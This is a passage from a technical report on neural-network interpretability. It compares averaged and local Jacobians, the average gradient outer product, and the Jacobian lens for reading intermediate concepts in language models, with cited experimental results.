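None of the example network's four regions has the average Jacobian, (1, 0). The average entry for x₂ is zero even though x₂ matters at B and C. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that such an average falsely suggests that the input has no influence. An average slope of zero can mean that an input never matters or that it has large effects in opposite directions, which cancel out.

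Averaging can also hide the directions that each Jacobian stretches most. Suppose a model with two inputs and two outputs has the Jacobian diag(1, 0.1) at one point and diag(0.1, 1) at another. Each matrix stretches one input direction ten times as much as the other. Their average is diag(0.55, 0.55), which stretches all directions equally, so someone who saw only the average would wrongly conclude that the model has no dominant direction at either point.

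Ostrow and colleagues prove a general version of this. They build matrices that share the same singular vectors and the same list of rapidly decreasing singular values, but they assign the values to the vectors in a random order for each matrix. Each singular value of the average matrix is then the mean of random draws from the list. As the number of matrices grows, the variance of that mean shrinks to zero, so all the singular values of the average approach the same number. The average's spectrum (its singular values in decreasing order) therefore flattens, even though each matrix's spectrum is steep.

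The proof shows only what can happen. A real model's Jacobians don't have randomly shuffled singular values, and any direction that the model stretches strongly and consistently will still be stretched strongly by the average Jacobian. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) computed an average Jacobian for the language model Gemma-2-2B over 1,000 prompts and found that its singular values decreased rapidly. Ostrow and colleagues studied the same model at a neighbouring layer and found that the average's spectrum differed from those of the individual Jacobians. The two results are compatible because a spectrum can change a lot without becoming flat.

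Averaging can also make the singular value spectrum steeper. The matrices diag(1, 1) and diag(1, −1) both preserve the length of every vector, but their average, diag(1, 0), preserves the first coordinate and maps the second to zero. A direction may therefore dominate the average only because its effects didn't cancel across samples while those of other directions did. However, the largest singular value of the average never exceeds the mean of the individual matrices' largest singular values.

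### Averaging squared slopes

We can prevent the cancellation by squaring each Jacobian, as JᵀJ, before averaging. This matrix has one row and one column per input. Its diagonal entries are the squared slopes for each input, and its other entries are the products of the slopes for two inputs, all summed over the outputs.

| Point | Jacobian | First row of JᵀJ | Second row of JᵀJ |
|---|---|---|---|
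| A | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| C | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| D | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Average | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |

The average of JᵀJ, written M, is diag(1.5, 0.5), so x₂ is visible again. For a unit vector z, zᵀMz is the mean squared slope of the output along z. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) point out in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that the eigenvector of M with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction in which small changes to the data have the largest mean squared effect.

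M combines the average Jacobian with the dispersion around it:

M = J̄ᵀJ̄ + mean of (J − J̄)ᵀ(J − J̄).

In the example, the first term is diag(1, 0) and the second is diag(0.5, 0.5). They add up to 1.5 for x₁, two thirds of it from the average, and 0.5 for x₂, all of it from dispersion.

Squaring removes the signs, so M shows that x₂ matters but not whether raising it raises or lowers the output. The off-diagonal entries have signs, which show whether two inputs tend to push the output in the same direction, but these entries can cancel in the average. The entry is 1 at B and −1 at C, so the average doesn't show that the network responds to x₁ + x₂ at B and to x₁ − x₂ at C.

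Squaring doesn't prevent flattening either. For diag(1, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 1), M is diag(0.505, 0.505), which again has no dominant direction. Squaring also gives extra weight to steep slopes. An input with a slope of 10 in one case out of 100 and zero in the rest has the same mean squared slope, 1, as an input with a slope of 1 in every case.

### Finding the directions that matter

One use of M is to reduce the number of inputs. If M has an eigenvalue of zero, the slope along its eigenvector is zero at every data point, so that direction can be dropped. For f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)² with independent standard normal inputs, the average Jacobian is zero, but the eigenvalues of M are 16 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1), which shows that the output depends only on x₁ + x₂. The method of active subspaces keeps only the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues.

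Derivative-based global sensitivity measures rank inputs by their slopes, usually squared, averaged over random or evenly spread points. For a model with one output, the averages of the squared slopes are the diagonal entries of M, but their values depend on the points chosen. If an analyst draws each input separately from its full range, many of the points will be off the data manifold, where the data do little to determine the slopes. The ranking may then depend on how the model behaves in regions where no real cases fall.

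Machine-learning researchers call M the average gradient outer product. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, 2022; later version in *Science*, 2024) used it to find what a network relied on to detect lipstick in photographs of faces. The network was right on 90.8% of test images, but the diagonal of M was largest around the eyes, not the lips. Giving every test face the same person's lips reduced accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eye region highlighted by M reduced it by 27.2. The pixels identified by M therefore mattered for large changes as well as small ones.

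Radhakrishnan and colleagues also proposed that M explains how networks learn. According to their "neural feature ansatz", the matrix WᵀW, computed from a layer's weights W, becomes proportional to the M computed from slopes with respect to that layer's input. On four tasks with face images, the correlation between the two matrices at the first layer was at least 0.97. They then built a learning method that computes M for a simple model, uses it to rescale the inputs, and repeats. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues tested this method on 120 datasets in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025). It averaged 85.1% accuracy, compared with 83.7% without the rescaling. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists monitoring and steering AI models among the method's more recent uses.

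The ansatz doesn't always hold, so an analyst can't always read a model's average sensitivity from its weights without computing Jacobians. Tansley and colleagues give a counterexample, which is the example network in rotated and rescaled coordinates. Its first-layer weights have rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so WᵀW is diag(2, 2), with equal entries for the two inputs. If the data fall equally often in all four regions, M is diag(1.5, 0.5) or a multiple of it, so the mean squared slope for x₁ is three times that for x₂. Raising M to a power, which later versions of the ansatz allow, can't make the two entries equal. Tansley and colleagues prove that a version of the ansatz holds for linear networks under certain training conditions. Boix-Adsera and colleagues construct other training settings in which the two matrices are nearly uncorrelated.

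The missing signs don't matter for measuring distance, because a change and its reverse should count equally. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used M to estimate how different two images look to a person. They used an image model whose early layer represents each small patch of an image by 384 numbers. They computed M for the effect of those numbers on the model's final output, averaged over patches from 100 photographs, and kept the 64 directions with the largest eigenvalues, which together accounted for 76.5% of the total squared sensitivity.

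On a standard set of distorted images, distances between the early representations correlated at 0.78 with human ratings. Measuring distance only along the 64 directions raised the correlation to 0.85. In one pair of images with nearly the same pixel error, people rated the heavily compressed image much worse than the one with coloured noise. The 64 directions retained 14.3% of the squared change that compression made to the early representation, but only 6.4% of that from noise. Computing M requires no human ratings, although Saini and colleagues used them to choose among 245 configurations.

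They also checked whether one average suits different images. Directions computed from a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with the general set, about the same as the 0.69 overlap between two methods of computing them for the same image. Here, the average seems to match a single image's directions about as well as two estimates for that image match each other.

### Reporting the mean, spread and mean square together

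The *NeuralSens* package reports three numbers for each input: the mean slope, the standard deviation of the slopes, and the root mean square, which is the square root of the mean squared slope. The first two determine the third, because the mean square equals the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. Reporting all three makes cancellation easy to notice. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to identify three species of iris from flower measurements. For the output that represents the species versicolor, two of the inputs had these slopes:

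| Input | Mean | Standard deviation | Root mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.042 |
| Sepal width | −0.002 | 0.039 | 0.039 |

The root mean square shows that the output is about as sensitive to sepal width as to sepal length, and the standard deviation shows that the effect of sepal width varies between flowers. The mean alone would make sepal width look irrelevant.

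Pizarroso and colleagues interpret a mean and standard deviation both near zero as no relationship, a nonzero mean with a small standard deviation as a linear relationship, and a large standard deviation as a nonlinear one. They don't set a threshold for "small". A large standard deviation can also come from an interaction. In x₁x₂, for example, the slope for x₁ is x₂, so the output is linear in x₁ for any fixed x₂. Plotting the slopes for x₁ against x₁, which the package can also do, helps separate the two cases. In the Madrid model, the slopes for temperature rise with temperature, whereas in x₁x₂ the slopes for x₁ are unrelated to x₁ if the inputs are independent.

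To test whether the three numbers depend on training, Pizarroso and colleagues trained 50 networks of each of three sizes on their simulated data, with different starting weights. The numbers hardly varied among the networks large enough to predict well. They conclude that any network that predicts accurately enough will have the same slopes. This doesn't hold in general, since the travel-choice networks had similar accuracy but very different elasticities. The simulated data determined the slopes unusually well because they had three unrelated inputs and little noise.

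### Averages within subgroups

When an input's effects differ between cases, another option is to divide the cases into groups with similar effects and report the average for each group. Scholbeck and colleagues do this with a decision tree that predicts the size of the effect from the inputs. They use forward differences, but the same procedure works with slopes.

They applied it to a model of house prices in Boston districts to see how the predicted price changes when the average number of rooms rises by one. Over all districts, the mean effect was $5,430, and the standard deviation was 68% of the mean. The tree divided the districts into four groups. One group contained 113 districts with an average of no more than 6.4 rooms per home and a small share of low-status residents, as the dataset defines them. In this group, the mean effect was $6,790, and the standard deviation was only 31%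 of the mean. The overall mean understates the typical effect in these districts by about a fifth.

Dividing the standard deviation by the mean works badly when effects cancel, because the mean is then close to zero. For x₂ in the example network, the ratio is infinite. The standard deviation alone is a safer way to judge whether a group needs splitting.

A tree can separate the conflicting slopes for x₂ with two cuts. Points with x₂ above 1.5 (B) have a slope of 1, points with x₂ below 0 (C) have a slope of −1, and the points in between (A and D) have a slope of 0. With more data, the tree would need many more cuts, because each cut uses a single input and the borders between the network's regions are diagonal. Groups defined by x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would be exact but harder to describe to someone who thinks in terms of the original inputs.

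The groups can also be unstable. Scholbeck and colleagues note that small changes in the data can produce a very different tree, although different trees sometimes lead to similar groups. Their formula for a confidence interval around each group's average gives roughly $6,400 to $7,200 for the 113 districts. This interval is probably too narrow, because the formula assumes the groups were fixed in advance, but the tree was built by splitting the same data into groups with similar effects. Calculating the averages on cases that weren't used to build the tree would avoid this bias.

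## Do average Jacobians explain language models better than local ones?

Average Jacobians are usually better at revealing a concept that a language model has worked out but not written, such as "spider" when the question is how many legs a web-spinning animal has. Local Jacobians give word probabilities closer to the model's actual output, and they are better at revealing the intermediate results of arithmetic.

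### Averaging over one relation

Hernandez and colleagues (2023) used average Jacobians to approximate how a language model recalls a single relation, such as which instrument a musician plays. They computed the Jacobian of the model's vector for the answer with respect to its vector for the musician, and averaged it over a few examples. The resulting linear map turns the vector for Miles Davis into one for "trumpet".

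If sᵢ is the vector for musician i and F(sᵢ) is the vector for the instrument, the linear approximation for another musician s is F(sᵢ) + Jᵢ(s − sᵢ). Averaging these approximations gives

F(s) ≈ J̄s + b, where b is the average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ.

This works for new musicians only if the model retrieves every musician's instrument in much the same way. The examples all concern the same relation, so their Jacobians have a reasonable chance of being similar.

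### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens applies the same idea to text of every kind. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Take the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and the final residual stream at the same position or a later one, t′. The lens for layer ℓ is the average of the Jacobians between them,

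J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

over 1,000 texts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards. Later positions matter because attention carries information forward. A model may recall a musician's instrument when it reads the name, for example, and use it only several words later.

Each text has 128 tokens, which makes 8,256 pairs of positions, so the average covers about 8.3 million Jacobians. Gurnee and colleagues add up the final vectors at all positions before differentiating, so one backward pass gives one row of the summed Jacobian for every starting position. This doesn't give the individual Jacobians, but only the average is needed here.

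The published code differs slightly from the formula. *REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to AI agents, points out that the code sums over the later positions and averages only over the starting ones. When the texts are of equal length, the result is the plain average over pairs multiplied by a constant. This doesn't affect the readout, because the next step normalises the result. Averaging first over the later positions for each starting position would matter, because the last token of a text, which can affect only its own position, would then count as much as the first, which can affect all 128.

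To read an activation h_ℓ, we multiply it by J_ℓ, normalise the result and apply the model's own unembedding matrix W_U:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a description of the activation. Each row of W_U J_ℓ corresponds to one token and is a direction in the residual stream. Researchers can add, remove or swap these directions to see whether the model's answer changes.

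Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. The tuned lens instead trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output.

*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on the open model Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26.

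Gurnee and colleagues argue that the token directions form a "global workspace", a small set of contents that a model can report and reason with. They draw the analogy from a theory of conscious access in humans, but take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

### Why average over so many texts?

According to Gurnee and colleagues, a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word when a concept is active with the particular use of that concept in the prompt. Averaging is meant to isolate the general disposition.

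Suppose a direction in the activations represents "spider". In each of ten prompts, a step along it raises the logit of "spider" by 0.5 and the logit of one other word by 2. The other word is different in each prompt, such as "eight" in a question about legs and "silk" in a question about webs. In the local Jacobian for the first prompt, "eight" ranks above "spider". In the average over all ten, "spider" ranks first, because its slope is still 0.5 while each of the other words has a slope of only 0.2. Averaging divides each prompt-specific effect by ten, even though no slopes cancel.

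Gurnee and colleagues varied the number of texts used to fit the lens from 1 to 1,000 on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With as few as 10 texts, the lens found intermediate concepts better than the logit lens and the tuned lens did, and more texts improved it only modestly. Ten texts still contain more than 80,000 pairs of positions, so a lens fitted to them is very different from a local Jacobian. Even the lens fitted to one text is an average over that text's positions, applied to activations from other prompts.

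They also tried freezing attention, which keeps the attention weights fixed, as the detached Jacobian does. This made little difference to the concepts the lens found, but it could increase the effect of removing a token's direction from the activations. One possible reason is that freezing attention removes the slopes for attention scores, which can change sign from prompt to prompt, as in the earlier examples. It keeps the slopes for values, which are the attention weights themselves and so are never negative.

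Restricting the average to the same position, or to strictly later ones, also left the results fairly similar, as did using the median instead of the mean and choosing the texts differently. Stopping at the second-to-last layer gave slightly better readouts than continuing to the last, perhaps because the last layer specialises in adjusting next-word probabilities.

### How much do the Jacobians differ?

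Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 exact Jacobians for each of four models, at eight positions in each of 96 texts. The texts included Wikipedia articles in six languages, computer code, maths problems, news, poems, contracts and recipes. Each Jacobian describes how a change in the middle layer at one token affects the last layer at the next token.

In two-dimensional plots for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, the average Jacobian looked different from the individual Jacobians used to compute it, both in its 100 largest singular values and in the corresponding directions.

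The plots show that the average isn't a typical Jacobian, but they don't show its coherence. The collection is also unusually varied. Researchers often fit a lens to English Wikipedia text alone, and the Jacobians from an Arabic article and a database query probably differ more than those from two English articles.

### Which effects survive the average?

For any direction v in the activations, Ostrow and colleagues split the length of J̄v into three factors. Magnitude is the size of the effect of a step along v, averaged over all contexts and distances between tokens. Lag coherence measures how much of that effect remains after averaging over the distances within each context. Context coherence measures how much of what remains is left after also averaging over contexts.

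Suppose a step along v changes a single output by these amounts:

| | One token later | Two tokens later | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Context 2 | −4 | 2 | −1 |

The magnitude is the average size of the four effects, which is 3. The two context averages have sizes 3 and 1, with a mean of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/3. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2. Multiplying the three factors gives 3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1, the size of the overall average. These ratios use lengths, whereas the coherence defined earlier in this report uses squared lengths.

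A direction therefore stands out in the lens if its effects are large, stay the same over many tokens (lag coherence), and are similar in different texts (context coherence). The topic of a document is likely to have high lag coherence because it stays the same for many words, whereas the type of word that comes next changes too quickly. Ostrow and colleagues illustrate low context coherence with the example of adding "today is opposite day" to a prompt, which would change how the model should process everything else.

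The product of the factors equals the singular value, so it has to be large for the leading directions of the lens. Whether each factor is large separately, and on new text, has to be measured. Ostrow and colleagues fitted lenses to 512 Wikipedia articles and measured the factors on 80 other texts, including dialogues, poems and contracts. All three factors fell steadily from the first direction of the lens to the fiftieth. Directions from principal component analysis showed no such clear order.

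They also tested the theory on small transformers trained on sequences generated by three known hidden variables, each of which moved around a ring of states. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them from most to least persistent, as predicted. When they differed in speed, the lens ranked the stationary variable first and the fastest last, in every training run at one layer and in all but one run at the other layer.

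The results were noisier when the tokens represented some variables more consistently than others. One variable's tokens had their meaning reversed half the time, so the theory predicted a context coherence of zero, but the transformers had learned to process that variable much more consistently than predicted.

Averaging suppresses fast changes, so a concept missing from the lens may still be important to the model. For example, an effect of +1, −1, +1, −1 on successive tokens averages to zero. Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply the Jacobians by a wave before averaging. A wave that alternates in the same way turns all four effects into +1. In the small transformers, changing the wave's frequency picked out variables that moved at different speeds.

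### A few pairs of positions carry most of the energy

Yan and colleagues looked at which pairs of positions contribute to the average Jacobian in the language model Qwen3-8B. They defined the energy of a pair as the squared norm of its Jacobian and found that a small share of pairs has most of the energy in each layer. The energy becomes more concentrated towards the end of the model.

Most of the high-energy pairs followed one of two patterns. In some, the two positions were the same or close together, so the activation mainly affected the next few words. Others involved particular tokens that influenced many later positions or were influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues associate these tokens with important concepts. Some might instead be tokens near the start of the text that attract attention regardless of their meaning. To avoid such tokens, Ostrow and colleagues skipped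 the first 16 tokens when fitting their lenses.

Energy exaggerates how much a few pairs dominate the lens, because it squares the norms and the lens doesn't. Suppose 10% of the Jacobians have a norm of 10 and the rest have a norm of 1. The large ones account for 92% of the energy but only 53% of the sum of the norms. The many small Jacobians can still affect the average considerably if they point in similar directions.

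To test whether the small Jacobians add mostly noise, Yan and colleagues left them out. They fitted each lens to the same 200 texts and counted the combinations of layer and position where an expected concept appeared among the top ten words.

| Pairs kept | Average over six sets of prompts | Two-step factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18.7 | 16.6 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 | 15.6 |
| Top 20% | 22.1 | 16.4 |
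| Top 10% | 22.0 | 15.8 |
| Top 1% | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Same position only | 17.1 | 13.3 |
| Different positions only | 15.0 | 16.8 |

Keeping the top 10% or 20% raised the average count by about 18%, mostly because of gains on multilingual prompts, arithmetic and misspelled words. It didn't help with two-step factual questions, and keeping only the top 1% was worse than keeping everything. Pairs with different positions did worse on average than same-position pairs, but better on the two-step questions, where the model may have to carry a recalled fact forward.

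The count increases when a concept appears at more layers and positions of the same prompt, so a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the lens found concepts in more prompts. Yan and colleagues also didn't compare their filter with a random selection of 10% or 20% of the pairs, and they describe the work as in progress.

### Average against local on the same prompts

Mackey and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They took activations from three models and multiplied the same activations by the average Jacobian, fitted to 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text, and separately by the exact Jacobian for the prompt. They compared the resulting word probabilities with each model's own and checked where the expected intermediate word ranked.

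Mackey and colleagues took the prompts from the same six sets, published by Gurnee and colleagues, that they used in their test of off-manifold slopes. Depending on the set, the unstated word stands for the intermediate step in a factual question, an intermediate result in arithmetic, a concept to be translated, a rhyme for the next line of a poem, the correct spelling of a misspelled word, or an emotion that a passage implies. For each prompt, they recorded the best rank that the unstated word reached at any tested layer. They then took the median for each set and averaged the six medians.

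| Model and Jacobian | Distance from the model's output (KL divergence) | Mean median rank | Expected word ranked first | Expected word in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B, average | 10.4 | 462 | 19.5% | 40.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B, local | 6.8 | 466 | 29.5% | 41.4% |
| OLMo-2 7B, average | 7.3 | 251 | 20.4% | 50.7% |
| OLMo-2 7B, local | 4.1 | 461 | 28.6% | 39.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, average | 4.7 | 24 | 30.5% | 60.4% |
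| LLaMA-3.2 3B, local | 3.3 | 187 | 23.8% | 48.3% |

The local Jacobian gave probabilities closer to the model's output in all three models. The average Jacobian gave better mean ranks in LLaMA and OLMo, and the two were almost equal in Qwen. But the local Jacobian put the expected word first more often in Qwen and OLMo, so LLaMA is the only model in which the average did better by every measure of finding the concept.

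The mean ranks depend heavily on one set of prompts. The table below gives the median rank for each set, with the average Jacobian first and the local one second.

| Prompts | Qwen | OLMo | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step facts | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |
| Multilingual | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Misspellings | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |
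| Poetry | 1.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Associations | 2,658 / 2,502.5 | 1,461.5 / 2,247.5 | 114.5 / 980.5 |

Neither Jacobian did well on associations, such as implied emotions, where the best median rank was 114.5. These large ranks dominate the overall mean. Without them, the mean for the average Jacobian is 23 in Qwen, 9 in OLMo and 6 in LLaMA, compared with 59, 104 and 29 for the local one. So although the two appear tied in Qwen overall, the average Jacobian is clearly better there on facts, translation and spelling.

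On arithmetic, by contrast, the local Jacobian did better than the average one in every model. Its median rank was 1 in Qwen and OLMo, so it ranked the intermediate result first for at least half of the problems. This probably accounts for much of its overall lead in the share of words ranked first, since each problem set counts equally. But only 25 arithmetic problems were left after Mackey and colleagues used others to choose their settings.

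The comparison with the model's output also depends on the measure. Mackey and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between each Jacobian's result and the model's final vector, and the average Jacobian did slightly better than the local one in all three models. In LLaMA, the similarity was 0.61 for the average and 0.52 for the local Jacobian. Two vectors can point in similar directions and still give different probabilities, because some directions in the residual stream affect the logits much more than others.

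### Why the two give different answers

In the spider example, the local Jacobian favours "eight" because the prompt asks about legs. Its probabilities are therefore closer to the model's output, but it can rank the intermediate concept, "spider", lower. The average Jacobian favours "spider" but predicts the output less well.

Mackey and colleagues suggest that prompt-specific information adds noise to the local Jacobian's readouts. That information is noise when the goal is to identify which concepts are present, but it is the relevant part when the goal is to explain why the model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt.

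Gurnee and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the three lenses they compared, the tuned lens predicted the model's next word best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens did worst through most of the network. But the Jacobian lens found intermediate concepts best on all six sets of prompts, while the tuned lens tended to give the final answer instead. A method's accuracy in predicting the output is therefore a poor guide to how well it reveals the intermediate steps.

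Even an exact local Jacobian doesn't reproduce the output in this test, because the readout uses Jh with no constant added. In LLaMA and Qwen, each block of the network normalises the activation before using it. If a single block adds an update u to h, making h 1% longer leaves u unchanged, so the result, h + u, changes by 0.01h. This means Jh = h, and the readout leaves out u.

The arithmetic results need a different explanation. A model may represent numbers on curved shapes such as circles, where the direction for "one more" depends on the current number. Averaging over many texts would blur these directions, while the local Jacobian would use the right one. Mackey and colleagues found some support for this in OLMo. A curved representation would lie off the manifold's tangent directions, and the part of the activation that lies there gave better arithmetic ranks than the whole activation.

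Alternatively, the test may be easier for the local Jacobian when the answer, like the intermediate result, is a number. If its readout ranks digits highly in general because the model is about to write one, the intermediate result will also rank near the top. Comparing its rank with the ranks of numbers unrelated to the problem would help separate the two explanations.

### Slopes along the manifold cancel in later layers

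In later layers, slopes along the data manifold cancel more when averaged over inputs. Mackey and colleagues measured this by comparing the size of the Jacobian's tangent part with that of the whole Jacobian, both at individual inputs and after averaging.

| Model and layer | Tangent part as a share of the norm, individual inputs | Tangent part as a share of the norm, average | Relative coherence |
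|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layer 12 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Qwen, layer 24 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| OLMo, layer 16 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| OLMo, layer 28 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| LLaMA, layer 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| LLaMA, layer 24 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Relative coherence is the coherence of the tangent part divided by the coherence of the whole Jacobian. In Qwen, the tangent part makes up a similar share of the individual Jacobians at both layers, but by layer 24 most of it has disappeared from the average.

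This loss can occur even when the model responds consistently to real changes. Suppose the activations lie on a circle and the later layers pass them on unchanged. The Jacobian is then the identity matrix everywhere, so its coherence is 1. Its tangent part has a coherence of 0.5 because the tangent direction changes around the circle. The tangent part keeps only the vertical direction at (1, 0) and only the horizontal direction at (0, 1).

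In a space with many dimensions, this effect can be much stronger. If the Jacobian were the identity and the tangent directions were random, the relative coherence would equal the share of dimensions that are tangent. At layer 24 of Qwen, that share is about 0.09, not far below the measured relative coherence of 0.13. Jacobians get closer to the identity near the end of a model, so much of the loss there could come from tangent directions that differ between activations. OLMo's tangent parts agree far more than this calculation predicts.

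### Replications and objections

The experiments of Mackey and colleagues also independently test whether the Jacobian lens improves on the logit lens. Over all 371 test prompts, the median rank of the expected word improved with the Jacobian lens from 39 to 24 in Qwen and from 6 to 5 in LLaMA, but worsened from 10 to 14 in OLMo. The logit lens ranked the expected word first more often in OLMo and LLaMA.

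Results varied widely between tasks, which the overall figures don't show. In OLMo, the Jacobian lens improved the median rank for misspelled words from 31 to 3, but worsened it for arithmetic from 1 to 11. Gurnee and colleagues had found an advantage on every set of prompts, so the benefit may depend on the model. Mackey and colleagues' tests also differed from theirs in using much smaller models, fitting the lens to Wikipedia text and examining only five or six layers of each model.

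Smaller replications have had mixed results as well. The spider example in *J-Space* reproduces the finding that the Jacobian lens can show a concept several layers before the logit lens does, but it uses only one prompt, and the experimenter knew the answer. The LessWrong post that checked the derivatives on GPT-2 reported a failed replication.

A readable list of words doesn't establish that the model uses the concept. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on how neural networks work internally, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution that researchers need to think carefully about what the presence of information in a network implies. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses the concept by changing the activations. When they swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", Claude's answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. On two-step questions,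 removing the lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output probabilities about twice as much as removing the logit lens's or the tuned lens's direction.

These interventions are good evidence that the directions affect the model's reasoning, but they often fail. In a test that exchanged concepts such as France and China in several kinds of question, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 of 192 when the exchange was twice as strong. The experiments also compare the Jacobian lens only with the logit and tuned lenses. Nobody has yet shown with interventions that directions from the average Jacobian affect a model's reasoning more than those from the local one.

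Other objections concern the vocabulary. The lens has one direction for each token, so it has no single direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, such as 22 in a model that splits numbers into digits. Some tokens are fragments of words or have several meanings, and one concept can have different tokens in different languages. *J-Space* also points out that the lens can miss anything the model represents in a form that isn't ready to be put into words.

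Combining several tokens can reduce some of these problems. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose et al., 2026) uses average Jacobians to measure a model's uncertainty. Words for doubt and certainty are chosen, the lens is used to find each word's direction, and the average certainty direction is subtracted from the average doubt direction. This gives one direction for each of four kinds of uncertainty: ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general doubt. Projecting the activations onto these directions shows which kind is strongest at each token of the model's reasoning.

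Moving the activations along these directions made the models hesitate and lose confidence even on simple questions. Braun and colleagues also computed a score by multiplying the signal from the lens by the average uncertainty in the model's next-word probabilities. On three models and four benchmarks, this score predicted wrong answers better than established methods did, including when they controlled for the length of the reasoning. Because the score includes the model's uncertainty, its success isn't due to the average Jacobian alone.

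## When does disagreement undermine an explanation, and what helps?

Disagreement between Jacobians undermines an explanation when the explanation applies a Jacobian to inputs where it no longer holds. A claim about a small change to one patient's data depends only on that patient's Jacobian, even if every other patient has a different one. A claim about a large change, or about patients in general, is safe only if the Jacobian stays similar across the whole change or across all those patients.

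### Testing a claim with a finite step

The simplest test is to make the change in question, rerun the model and compare the output with the Jacobian's prediction. In the example network, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the Jacobian at A = (2, 1) is (2, 0), so it predicts that changing x₂ leaves the output at 4.

| Change in x₂ | New input | Predicted output | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
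| +0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 4 | 4 |
| +2 | (2, 3) | 4 | 5 |
| −2 | (2, −1) | 4 | 4 |
| −4 | (2, −3) | 4 | 5 |

The prediction is right as long as x₂ stays between −2 and 2. Beyond those values, the input enters another linear region. From the correct slope at A, someone could conclude that raising x₂ by 0.5 has no effect, which is true. They could also conclude that raising it by 2 has no effect, or that the model ignores x₂, and both of those are false.

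Testing one input at a time can miss errors in the Jacobian's predictions. At A, lowering x₁ by 0.6 gives 2.8 and raising x₂ by 0.6 gives 4, both as predicted. Making both changes gives 3.0 instead of the predicted 2.8, because the combination switches off the second unit. Abe and Asai (2025), in *Towards a perturbation-based explanation for medical AI as differentiable programs*, propose the Jacobian as an explanation for medical models but acknowledge that it does not capture such interactions, and suggest adding higher derivatives. In a ReLU network, those derivatives are zero inside every region, so rerunning the model with both changes is more informative.

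*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. An explanation is faithful only with respect to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance, and it must meet two conditions. First, its scores must predict the effects of those changes to within the tolerance. Second, the model's training must have covered inputs like the changed ones. The paper argues that gradients fail the first condition, because they describe smaller changes than people have in mind, and that methods that blank out inputs fail the second. At A, the gradient meets the first condition for a step of 0.5 but fails it for a step of 2.

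### Small changes that redraw the map

Two nearly identical inputs can have the same output and very different Jacobians. In the example network, the output is exactly 3 at both (1.5, 1.45) and (1.45, 1.55), which are only 0.11 apart. But a border runs between them, so the Jacobian turns 45 degrees, from (2, 0) at the first point to (1, 1) at the second.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, showed that this happens with photographs. They took 512 images that a network classified correctly and computed maps with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those for a reference input. Then they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed, but on average the original and new maps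 shared less than 30% of their 1,000 highest-scoring pixels.

An overlap of 30% is still far above the 2% or so expected by chance in an image of 50,000 pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that random changes did not substantially alter the overall shape of the maps. Deliberate changes did more damage, and in one example moved the focus of the map from a truck to the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to disrupt.

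They explain the fragility with the Hessian H, since a small change δ in the input changes the gradient by about Hδ. For a model with a single nonlinear unit, g(w · x), where w has length 1, every slope changes by the proportion

(w · δ) g″ / g′.

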